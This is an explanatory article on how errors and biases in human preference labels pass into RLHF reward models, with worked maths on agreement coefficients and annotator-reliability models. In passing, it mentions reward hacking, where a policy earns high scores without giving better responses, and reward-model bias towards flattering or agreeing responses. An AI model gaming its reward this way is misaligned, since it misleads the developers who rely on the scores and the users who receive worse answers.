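# How Annotation Failures Pass into Reward Models and Learned Values

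## The path from human comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of which response is better. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, late in training. These models first learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This gives them knowledge and fluency, but they tend to continue a user's text instead of answering it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The raw model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about state governors, internet gambling law and the numbering of calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and related training, answered in two sentences.

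The method began outside language in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games from people's choices between clips of play. From 2019, researchers applied it to text. Most later accounts start from the recipe for InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2022, and OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT in nearly the same way. The method has practical appeal because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer for a model to imitate, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

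Much of the comparisons' effect is on the model's manner. In one of Lambert's examples, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one acknowledges the stress first and then suggests a single practice run. Neither reply is false, and a model whose training rewarded the second kind will tend to produce it. "Learned values" means tendencies of this sort in the trained model, such as when it agrees with a user, refuses, hedges or elaborates. The term does not imply that the model holds or lacks moral principles, and it is unrelated to "value" in reinforcement learning, which means a numerical estimate of future reward.

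### From a prompt to a label

Developers start with a model they have already trained to follow instructions, using example questions and answers. For InstructGPT, they used roughly 10,000 examples. They then collect prompts and have the model produce two or more responses to each, sampling with some randomness so that the responses differ. They prefer to sample from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because different models produce different kinds of responses, and comparisons of one model's responses transfer imperfectly to another's.

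Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is only "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and recommends checking a recent source. The annotator, the person judging the responses, preferred the second. The prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice together make a preference pair. The label records which response won but not why. The annotator may have preferred it for the correct name, the greater length or the cautious tone.

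Annotators usually work from guidelines, which are written instructions on what counts as better. Many developers buy annotation from a data vendor. *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in the same book, describes buyer and vendor agreeing on long documents full of corner cases and priorities. Labels then arrive in weekly batches. The first weeks serve partly to calibrate the instructions, and buyers should expect to throw out a larger share of those early batches than of later ones.

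Annotation guidelines vary widely in how much they leave to annotators' judgment. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, contrasts two projects from 2022. The InstructGPT researchers wrote instructions, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and stated that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. When recruiting annotators, they treated less than 75% agreement with their own labels as a reason to reject a candidate, though not an absolute one. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They banned a few people for very poor work but did not otherwise filter annotators by agreement.

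Annotators see the responses side by side on a screen and usually record their preference on a graded scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better," with a tie in the middle. An eight-point scale, which Anthropic used in its early work, has no midpoint, so annotators must prefer one response. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the grade to a binary signal before training, so slight and strong preferences count the same.

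When several annotators judge the same pair of responses, developers must combine their labels, a step called aggregation. If three of four annotators prefer response A, a majority vote records "A" and discards the dissent. Developers can instead record the share, 75% for A, which preserves the disagreement in the training data. Coyne observes that published projects rarely fully justify such choices.

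### The reward model

During training, the model produces far more responses than annotators could judge, so developers train a reward model to judge them instead. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as a score. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the part that outputs words with a small component that outputs the score.

The pairs contain no scores to copy, only winners and losers. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, supplies the link. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that item A beats item B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength is written as e raised to a score r, the formula becomes

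P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Everything depends on the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). A gap of 0 means a predicted 50% preference for A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, so a score means something only in comparison with another score for the same prompt.

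Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the labels. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the response the annotator chose 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had clicked the other response by mistake, the same two scores would give a loss of 1.31, and training would adjust them about 2.7 times as strongly, in the wrong direction. Across many pairs, such adjustments partly offset each other, and how much they do depends on what kind of mistakes annotators make.

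The formula has one score per response and no term for the annotator, so it assumes that all annotators judge in the same way. Liu and colleagues stress that annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that ignoring these differences can bias the estimated rewards.

### Training the policy

In the last stage the language model becomes what reinforcement learning calls the policy. It generates responses to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. If nothing restrained this process, the policy would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, and the policy maximises

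average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from those of the starting model. β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement.

This objective has an exact solution, which shows how scores affect behaviour. The ideal policy takes the starting model's odds of producing response A over response B and multiplies them by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β). With β at 1, a reward gap of 1 makes A about 2.7 times likelier relative to B than before. With a lighter penalty, β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Real training only approximates this solution, but a light penalty can turn a modest preference in the scores into near-certainty in the output.

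Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative from 2023, rearranges the same solution to express reward in terms of the policy. The reward gap between two responses equals β times the difference in how much the policy has raised the log-probability of each. Developers can put that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, so a wrong label affects the policy directly.

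Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model, and it doesn't change the policy's parameters. The system generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Researchers often use it as a baseline for RLHF because raising N selects more strongly for high reward-model scores without further training.

### Error, bias and disagreement

Suppose that for some type of response pair, 73% of labels favour one response and 27% favour the other. This split could have at least three different causes, but the reward gap that best fits the labels is 1 in every case.

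The first possibility is random error. Annotators misclick, lose concentration or guess, and their mistakes are unrelated to the content of the responses. The flip rate is the share of labels that are reversed.

Systematic bias is label error that consistently favours some feature of a response. Lambert lists several such features, including length, formatting, a strong opening and agreement with the user's stated beliefs. Developers often leave these out of annotation guidelines because they do not think to warn annotators about tendencies that people generally share. The task set-up may add to the problem when annotators write the prompts themselves, because a flattering response then flatters the person labelling it.

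Genuine disagreement occurs when attentive annotators want different things from a response. Language researchers usually call such differences *human label variation*. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that they express differing human values, which developers lose when they discard every disagreement as a mistake.

Whether a dissenting label is a mistake depends on the annotators' role, and Coyne's analysis helps distinguish three possibilities. If annotators extend the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time for, the developers' view is the standard and departures from it are noise. If annotators provide evidence of what a community finds offensive, a 73–27 split is what the developers set out to measure. Annotators might also hold some authority as representatives of the public, in which case their vote determines the answer and there is no independent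 standard by which it could be wrong. A flip rate therefore makes sense only after someone has decided whose judgement counts as correct, which many projects do not specify.

The boundaries are also blurred in practice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores that individual annotators gave on similar prompts. In PRISM, the median annotator gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, on more than half of such pairs. Part of that gap may be legitimate, since the prompts were not identical. The rest could be because annotators were careless or had no settled preference to report.

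### Human labels among other signals in 2026

Developers now use two cheaper training signals alongside human comparisons. One comes from AI judges, language models that label responses in place of human annotators. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI judge's label costs less than a cent. The other is the automatically checkable reward, where a program tests whether a mathematical answer is right or code runs. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes a single training stage under this heading that covers mathematics, code and software engineering, as well as chat and safety.

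Developers still use human labels where quality is a matter of judgement. According to its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but the card gives no quantities. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used 82,000 preference pairs for its reward model. These included 40,000 human-annotated pairs from HelpSteer3 and 10,000 from HelpSteer2, as well as pairs generated by language models. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), has a separate RLHF stage that uses HelpSteer3, votes from the public comparison site Arena and synthetic safety data.

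The reward model in that stage is a newer, generative kind that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before it scores and ranks them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones and reduce the risk of reward hacking, where a policy earns high scores without giving better responses. Generative reward models still need labels, though. NVIDIA trains its version by comparing the model's ranking and helpfulness scores with "ground-truth" ones, which come from annotators' choices in the human-annotated part of the data.

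The balance between human and AI labels in the leading commercial models is not public. Lambert reports that companies often regard their human data as a major technical advantage, and offers the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. This difference can only be relative, since the same book lists biases in human labels. It suggests why developers mix the two, and why a check for random error will miss many of an AI judge's mistakes.

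### What the dataset leaves out

Most preference pairs get one label from one annotator. The experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) use MultiPref, an unusual dataset with four labels per pair, two from experts with graduate degrees and two from other paid annotators. For training, the researchers kept only one of the four, chosen at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". MultiPref also records how long each annotation took and which of its 227 annotators made it.

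Public datasets often omit annotator identities and timestamps. The standard loss doesn't use them, since it needs only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

These omissions limit which failures an outsider can find later. With only one label per pair, nobody can tell whether a second annotator would have agreed. Without annotator identities, an outsider can't isolate the labels of someone who clicked at random, or tell a consistent minority view from scattered mistakes. Without timestamps, an outsider can't see that an annotator judged two long essays in four seconds, or that the labels got worse towards the end of a shift.

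## Measuring agreement between annotators, and what it cannot show

When a project collects two or more labels for the same preference pair, it can measure how often annotators agree. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. It is hard to compare across tasks because annotators who guess also agree some of the time, and how often they do depends on the number of options. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, reports that its researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time when choosing among four responses, where guessing would have produced 25%. With two responses, guessing would produce 50%, so 60% agreement would mean much less.

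### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, from 1960, measures how far two annotators got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the raw agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if both annotators kept their overall mix of labels but assigned them without looking at the items. It equals the product of the two annotators' shares for each label, summed over all labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

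If two annotators agree on 63% of preference pairs and each picks the left-hand response half the time, chance agreement (P_e) is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.63 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.26. For the four-way comparisons, 60% agreement against a chance level of 25% gives a kappa of 0.47, so the lower percentage represents stronger agreement relative to chance.

Kappa can look surprisingly low when one label is much more common than the other. If two annotators screen 100 responses for harmful content and each flags five, but only one response is flagged by both, they agree on 92 of the 100. Yet P_e is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is only 0.16. Most of the raw agreement comes from the 91 responses that neither flagged, and kappa is low because their flags rarely match. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how AI models use remembered preferences, contains an extreme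 case. In one check of its material, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of judgements, but the agreement expected from their label frequencies alone was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010.

Choices between two responses suffer less from this because the responses are usually in arbitrary order, so the labels come out nearly even. For skewed labels, some researchers use Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and can move in the opposite direction from kappa. In simulations for *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), where annotators made random errors around a known answer, a kappa-style coefficient was lower when labels were very skewed, while AC1 was higher. This is a good reason to distrust the popular 1977 scale that calls certain ranges of kappa "moderate" or "substantial" regardless of the task.

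### Graded preferences and many annotators

Plain kappa counts "A is much better" against "A is slightly better" as a complete disagreement. Weighted kappa gives partial credit:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij)

O_ij is the share of items that the first annotator graded i and the second graded j, E_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is the penalty for that pair of grades. The penalty can be the distance between the grades or, in the quadratic version, its square. On a five-point scale, the quadratic penalty is 1 for neighbouring grades and 16 for opposite extremes.

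Weighted kappa suits graded preferences, but reward models usually train on binary labels. On a five-point scale with squared distances, "A is slightly better" against "B is slightly better" counts as 4 points of disagreement, the same as "A is much better" against a tie, although only the first disagreement reverses the binary label. A project that reports weighted kappa should therefore also report how often annotators agreed on the winner.

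Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels for the same item, and D_e is the average expected if labels were shuffled across items. The analyst chooses how to score disagreement, for example 0 or 1 for unordered labels and squared distance for numerical ratings. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, recommends alpha because it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. Fleiss' kappa also works with several annotators but requires the same number of labels for every item.

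James equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when two annotators assign unordered labels to every item. More exactly, apart from a small-sample correction, alpha then matches Scott's pi, which pools the two annotators' label frequencies. Kappa and alpha differ when the annotators lean in opposite directions. If one picks the left-hand response 70% of the time and the other picks it 30% of the time, chance agreement is 42% under Cohen's formula and 50% under the pooled one, so the same raw agreement gives a higher kappa than alpha.

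Vendors often spread preference work over many annotators who rarely see the same items. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used about 1,000 annotators for *HelpSteer2* and gave this sparse overlap as their reason for choosing quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa over Krippendorff's alpha or Fleiss' kappa. However, Krippendorff's alpha can also be calculated when each annotator rates only some of the items.

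### From agreement to accuracy

Developers usually want to know how often annotators are right, which agreement reveals only under assumptions. Suppose that every pair has a correct label, that both annotators find it with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = raw agreement

If two annotators agree 63% of the time, each is right with probability p = (1 + √0.26) / 2, or about 75.5%, which is higher than their rate of agreement.

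A perfect reward model, one that always scores the better response higher, would also score 75.5% against one annotator's labels, because it would disagree with the annotator whenever the annotator was wrong. Under these assumptions, no model can be expected to do better on new labels, because the annotators' mistakes are unpredictable.

Researchers often treat raw agreement as the ceiling. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers treated that rate as a practical upper bound and concluded that their model, at 65.68%, had closed most of the gap. By the formula above, the ceiling against a single expert's labels is about 83%, which leaves the model much more room to improve.

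*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) shows by simulation that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two artificial annotators followed the same rule with a lot of noise and agreed at a kappa of 0.16. A model trained on 1,000 of their labels agreed with them at about 0.35, because it had averaged out much of the noise and recovered the rule.

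Real annotators' errors are only partly independent. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time and researchers 73% of the time. A rough calculation that assumes independent errors puts everyone's accuracy at 83% to 84% and predicts that a majority vote of three annotators would match a researcher about 79% of the time. The observed figure was 77%, up from 72% for single annotators, so voting averaged out much of the error.

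The small shortfall could be chance, but annotators finding the same comparisons hard would also produce one. Researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. When annotators make errors on the same hard pairs, they agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, and the formula overstates their accuracy.

### Published figures for preference data

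The 63% agreement rate in the worked example comes from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured it between researchers and annotators, so it is a strong assumption that both groups were equally accurate. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the annotators would have been right only 66% of the time. The figure is also based on about 320 comparisons, so its margin of error is roughly five points either way, and the researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. In Wu (2026), *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 new participants judged HH-RLHF pairs and matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

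*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had not taken the screening test reached 77.3%, so careful selection does not always lead to higher agreement. Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), it was 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety when annotators judged them separately, but 62% when they gave one overall preference.

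Lambert notes that the largest recent open human preference datasets belong to NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Their published agreement is much higher, largely because of filtering, which removed labels and pairs without changing any annotator's judgements. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that three to five annotators graded each pair, and that the weighted kappa of their raw preferences was 0.489. The team then kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those spanned more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the pairs whose average rounded to a tie, 22% of the samples, raised it to 0.878.

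Keeping only the labels closest to each other raises agreement even when the labels are worthless. If five people choose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three will always match, so keeping the closest three would give 100% agreement. This selection also raises agreement on a graded scale, but by less.

In the original HelpSteer2, where annotators rated each response separately, the kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791. Some of that increase may be real improvement, since the team clarified the guidelines during the project. But the team and its vendor also discarded about half of all annotations, including those from people who consistently disagreed with others. Excluding people for disagreeing can remove careful annotators with minority views as well as careless ones.

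Filtering may still make sense for training, because a pair that splits annotators gives a weak signal. But the resulting kappa describes only the labels that remain, and does little to show whether a new annotator would agree on a new pair. HelpSteer2's public release leaves out the samples with high disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the full set from its creators, derived preferences from the differences between ratings, and found a weighted kappa of 0.389. This is not directly comparable with 0.791, because a difference between two ratings carries the noise of both. For MultiPref, they found 0.268.

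The same caution applies to newer figures. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report 0.890 after similar filtering, and they also credit recruitment and quality control. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a dataset spanning several media, has an alpha of 0.701, but the team also removed 15% of samples because annotators could not reach consensus. For the video comparisons in *Reward Lightning* (2026), annotators repeated calibration rounds until their agreement stabilised, then reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 on 1,000 randomly chosen pairs. In the table, figures from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest, and only rows with the same measure and similar filtering are comparable.

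| Data | Source | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Annotators with each other | 72% raw |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Training annotators with each other | 72.6% raw |
| HH-RLHF, 2022 | Bai and colleagues | Researchers with annotators | About 63% raw |
| HH-RLHF, rejudged 2026 | Wu | New participants with existing labels | 56.1% raw |
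| Chatbot responses, 2023 | *Safe RLHF* | Annotators, one overall preference | 61.65% raw |
| MultiPref | Zhang and colleagues | Annotators, graded preferences | Weighted κ 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, all annotations | Zhang and colleagues | Preferences derived from ratings | Weighted κ 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | Wang and colleagues | Direct preferences, before and after filtering | Weighted κ 0.489 and 0.878 |
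| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Wang and colleagues | Direct preferences after filtering | Weighted κ 0.890 |
| Several media, 2025 | *Omni-Reward* | PhD students with explicit criteria | α 0.701 |
| Research reports, 2026 | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Three experts per pair | 71.4% raw, Fleiss' κ 0.428 |
| Videos, 2026 | *Reward Lightning* | Annotators after calibration | Fleiss' κ 0.68 |

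### Agreement and validity

Agreement measures reliability, meaning whether different people apply the guidelines the same way. Validity is whether their labels capture what the developers meant to measure. *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, Artstein and Poesio's standard survey of agreement coefficients, describes reliability as a prerequisite for validity. Reliability does not guarantee validity, because annotators can make the same mistake. Bai and colleagues noticed that their annotators often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. If two annotators both fail to check such a link, they will agree on the wrong label.

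Agreement figures cannot reveal this kind of error. If the two annotators who agree on 63% of pairs shared a liking for length, it might make each of them choose the worse response 75.5% of the time on a fifth of pairs. Agreement would stay at 63%, because the formula gives the same result whether annotators are right 75.5% or 24.5% of the time. Their accuracy would fall to about 65%. A perfect reward model would then match about 65% of their labels, while one that had learned the bias would match 75.5%.

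Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, found a similar problem in simulations with known correct labels. When the annotators made random errors, the trained classifier was more accurate than it appeared, because some of the test labels were wrong. When the annotators overused one label, the classifier learned to overuse it too, and at lower levels of agreement it appeared more accurate than it was. If the true labels were hard to predict from the data, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8, which many researchers had treated as safe.

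High agreement among AI judges needs the same scrutiny. In *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, AI judges agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, and human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time. If the judges' errors were independent, 90% agreement would imply about 95% accuracy. But language models often learn from similar data, so shared errors could plausibly explain part of the agreement.

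Low agreement is just as ambiguous. If half the annotators always want a short answer and the other half a detailed one, kappa will be about zero even though nobody has made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement they studied in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to personal preferences and underspecified prompts. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends showing annotators the same items again, which is one way to tell such differences from carelessness. People with different but settled views should repeat their own choices while continuing to disagree with each other.

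## Estimating each annotator's reliability without an answer key

Agreement rates describe a group of annotators, but a developer looking at a split vote needs to know which annotators to believe. Preference data rarely comes with an answer key to check them against. Medical statisticians had the same problem with patient records, where several doctors take one patient's history, their notes conflict, and nobody can look up the truth. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway.

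An early latent reliability model infers each annotator's accuracy and the hidden correct labels together. It starts from a rough guess, counts each annotator's mistakes against the current estimate of the correct labels, and uses the resulting error rates to weight the votes and estimate the labels again. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The model assumes that each item i has one correct label t, which nobody observes. It describes annotator j by a confusion matrix, a table whose entry C_j(t, k) is the probability that the annotator answers k when the correct label is t. The model also includes π(t), the share of items whose correct label is t.

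The table gives more information than a single accuracy figure. Suppose an annotator picks the left-hand response in 95% of the pairs where it is better and in 35% of the pairs where it is worse. A click on the left multiplies the odds that the left-hand response is better by 0.95/0.35, or about 2.7. A click on the right multiplies the odds that the right-hand response is better by 0.65/0.05, or 13, because this annotator rarely picks the right-hand response by mistake. Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that biased annotators can agree poorly with other annotators and still provide a lot of information. A spammer, whose labels carry no information, has identical rows in the table, so those labels don't change the odds.

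The expectation step takes the current confusion matrices as given and computes the probability of each possible correct label for each item:

γ_i(t) = π(t) × Π_j C_j(t, y_ij) / Σ_t' [π(t') × Π_j C_j(t', y_ij)]

Here y_ij is the label that annotator j gave to item i, and the products run over the annotators who judged that item. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose one annotator with 90% accuracy prefers response A, two annotators with 60% accuracy prefer response B, and before the votes each response was equally likely to be better. If A is better, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, even though B won the vote. Six of the weaker annotators would all have to vote for B to outweigh the stronger one.

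The maximisation step then uses these probabilities as a provisional answer key and recounts everyone's mistakes:

C_j(t, k) = Σ_i γ_i(t) [y_ij = k] / Σ_i γ_i(t)

π(t) = (1/N) Σ_i γ_i(t)

The sums in the first formula cover the items that annotator j labelled, and the bracket equals 1 when the annotator answered k and 0 otherwise. N is the number of items. In the example, each of the two annotators who chose B would be counted as 0.2 correct and 0.8 mistaken.

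Analysts often use the vote shares as the first guess. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". Each round raises the likelihood of the observed labels or leaves it unchanged, so the estimates settle, though not always on the best solution.

Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to word meanings, with up to 25 online annotators per sentence. It produced labels with high estimated certainty for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. Preference projects that collect three to five labels per pair give the model much less data.

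### How agreement can reveal accuracy

For choices between two responses in random order, a short calculation shows why fallible annotators can reveal one another's accuracy. Let p be an annotator's accuracy and define the annotator's edge over guessing as e = 2p − 1, which is 0 for coin-tossing and 1 for perfection. If two annotators make independent errors, the kappa between them is simply the product of their edges:

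κ_12 = e_1 × e_2

Two annotators therefore give one equation with two unknowns, so many combinations of accuracies fit the same rate of agreement. A third annotator supplies two more equations, and then

e_1 = √(κ_12 × κ_13 / κ_23)

Suppose annotator 1 agrees with each of the other two 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. The kappas are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so annotator 1 has an edge of 0.8 and the others have edges of 0.2. Their accuracies, estimated without an answer key, are 90%, 60% and 60%, as in the worked example.

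As with two annotators, the reversed accuracies (here 10%, 40% and 40%) fit the data equally well, so the analyst has to assume that annotators mostly do better than chance. Walter and Irwig say in their review of similar methods in medicine, *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk*, that analysts can estimate error rates without a definitive answer only "under certain conditions".

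Annotators also need to share enough items. With 1,000 shared pairs, an observed agreement of 52% has a margin of error of about three points, so the true kappa could be zero. The estimate of the best annotator's reliability divides by that kappa, so it could be far off. More annotators help because the model can combine many comparisons.

### Item difficulty, spamming and short records

Dawid–Skene treats a mistake on an obvious item and a mistake on a subtle one alike. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added item difficulty in a model called GLAD:

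P(annotator j is correct on item i) = σ(α_j β_i)

α_j is the annotator's ability and β_i is the item's easiness. With an ability of 2, an annotator is right 88% of the time on an item of easiness 1, but only 62% of the time on one of easiness 0.25. A negative α describes someone who reverses the labels, perhaps after misreading the guidelines.

In one simulation, 50 annotators labelled 1,000 images, half of them easy enough for everyone to get right. On the hard half, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. Majority vote mislabelled 11.2% of all images, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. The simulation must have had one good annotator for every 25 who were close to guessing. The paper gives the reverse ratio, but with that many good annotators a majority vote would almost never fail. In a separate test, online workers judged whether the smiles in 160 real photographs were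 the kind that comes with enjoyment. GLAD's labels matched those of certified experts on 78% of the photographs, and majority vote's matched on 72%.

In GLAD, a capable annotator's accuracy never falls below 50%, however difficult the item is. The model therefore suits pairs that are hard to judge, but not pairs that mislead most people in the same direction, such as a confident wrong answer and a hesitant right one.

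*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) models spamming item by item. With probability θ_j, annotator j makes an effort and, by assumption, always gives the correct label. Otherwise the annotator spams, labelling by personal habit, such as always choosing the first option, regardless of the item. The researchers accept that effort does not guarantee a correct answer, but they kept the model simple because one with many parameters can fit coincidental patterns. If there are two options and the habit is coin-tossing, θ_j is twice the annotator's accuracy minus one, so someone with 90% accuracy spams on 20% of items.

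Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks for which experts had supplied answers. In the version with prior assumptions about annotators, θ had a correlation of 0.90 or 0.91 with annotators' real accuracy. An annotator's average kappa with the others had correlations of only 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13. MACE had a much smaller advantage in inferring the labels, recovering 93%, 94% and 99% of the correct ones, against 90%, 93% and 99% for majority vote. With ten labels per item, as in these datasets, voting already removes most errors, so the model is mainly useful for identifying the annotators who made them.

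Many annotators label too few items for their reliability to be estimated separately. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues) includes a dataset from an online game in which 294 players supplied 43,161 labels, but the median player labelled only 13 items. With four possible labels, each player's confusion matrix has 12 free numbers, and 13 labels are too few to estimate them well.

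Hierarchical Bayesian models treat each annotator as a draw from a population, estimate the population's average and spread, and pull uncertain individual estimates towards that average. Suppose the population averages 75% accuracy and the prior carries as much weight as 20 labels. An annotator with one correct answer out of five would get an estimate of (1 + 15) / (5 + 20), or 64%, instead of 20%. An annotator with 40 correct out of 200 would get 25%, because their 200 labels outweigh the prior's 20. Paun and colleagues found that models with annotator-specific parameters generally outperformed the others, but that those estimating each annotator separately could overfit.

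### Reliability inside the Bradley–Terry model

These models treat each item's label as a separate unknown. Preference data has more structure, because the labels are supposed to reflect underlying scores. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, put annotator reliability directly into the Bradley–Terry model and called the result Crowd-BT:

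P(annotator k prefers A to B) = η_k σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − η_k) σ(r(B) − r(A))

η_k is the probability that the annotator reports the true preference. At 1, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At 0.5, the prediction is 50% whatever the scores are, so the annotator's labels have no effect on them. At 0, the model reads every label in reverse. At 0.9, the predicted probability always stays between 10% and 90%, which limits how strongly a single contrary label can pull on a large reward gap.

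Chen and colleagues simulated 100 annotators of mixed quality, who gave 4,000 labels comparing pairs of 100 objects. When each label went to a different pair, Crowd-BT put 95.5% of object pairs in the right order, against 84.9% for ordinary Bradley–Terry. When ten annotators judged each of 400 pairs, the figures were 89.3% and 80.3%. Repeated labels were not necessary because every object appeared in about 80 comparisons, so annotators who had never judged the same pair could still be compared through the objects' scores.

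Preference datasets for language models usually lack this connection, since a typical response appears in only one pair. A reward model can provide a weaker connection by scoring similar responses similarly, but the reliability estimates then depend on how well the reward model generalises.

The gain was smaller with real annotators. In a task where 624 people compared texts by reading difficulty, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for ordinary Bradley–Terry and 66.9% for taking a majority vote on each pair first. The annotators were already fairly good, so there was less to correct.

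In another simulation, most annotators gave reversed labels and average quality was 33%. Crowd-BT reached the reversed solution when it started by assuming that every annotator was perfect, and it ordered only 10.9% of pairs correctly. When it started from each annotator's results on five gold questions, which have known answers, it ordered 89.7% correctly.

### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

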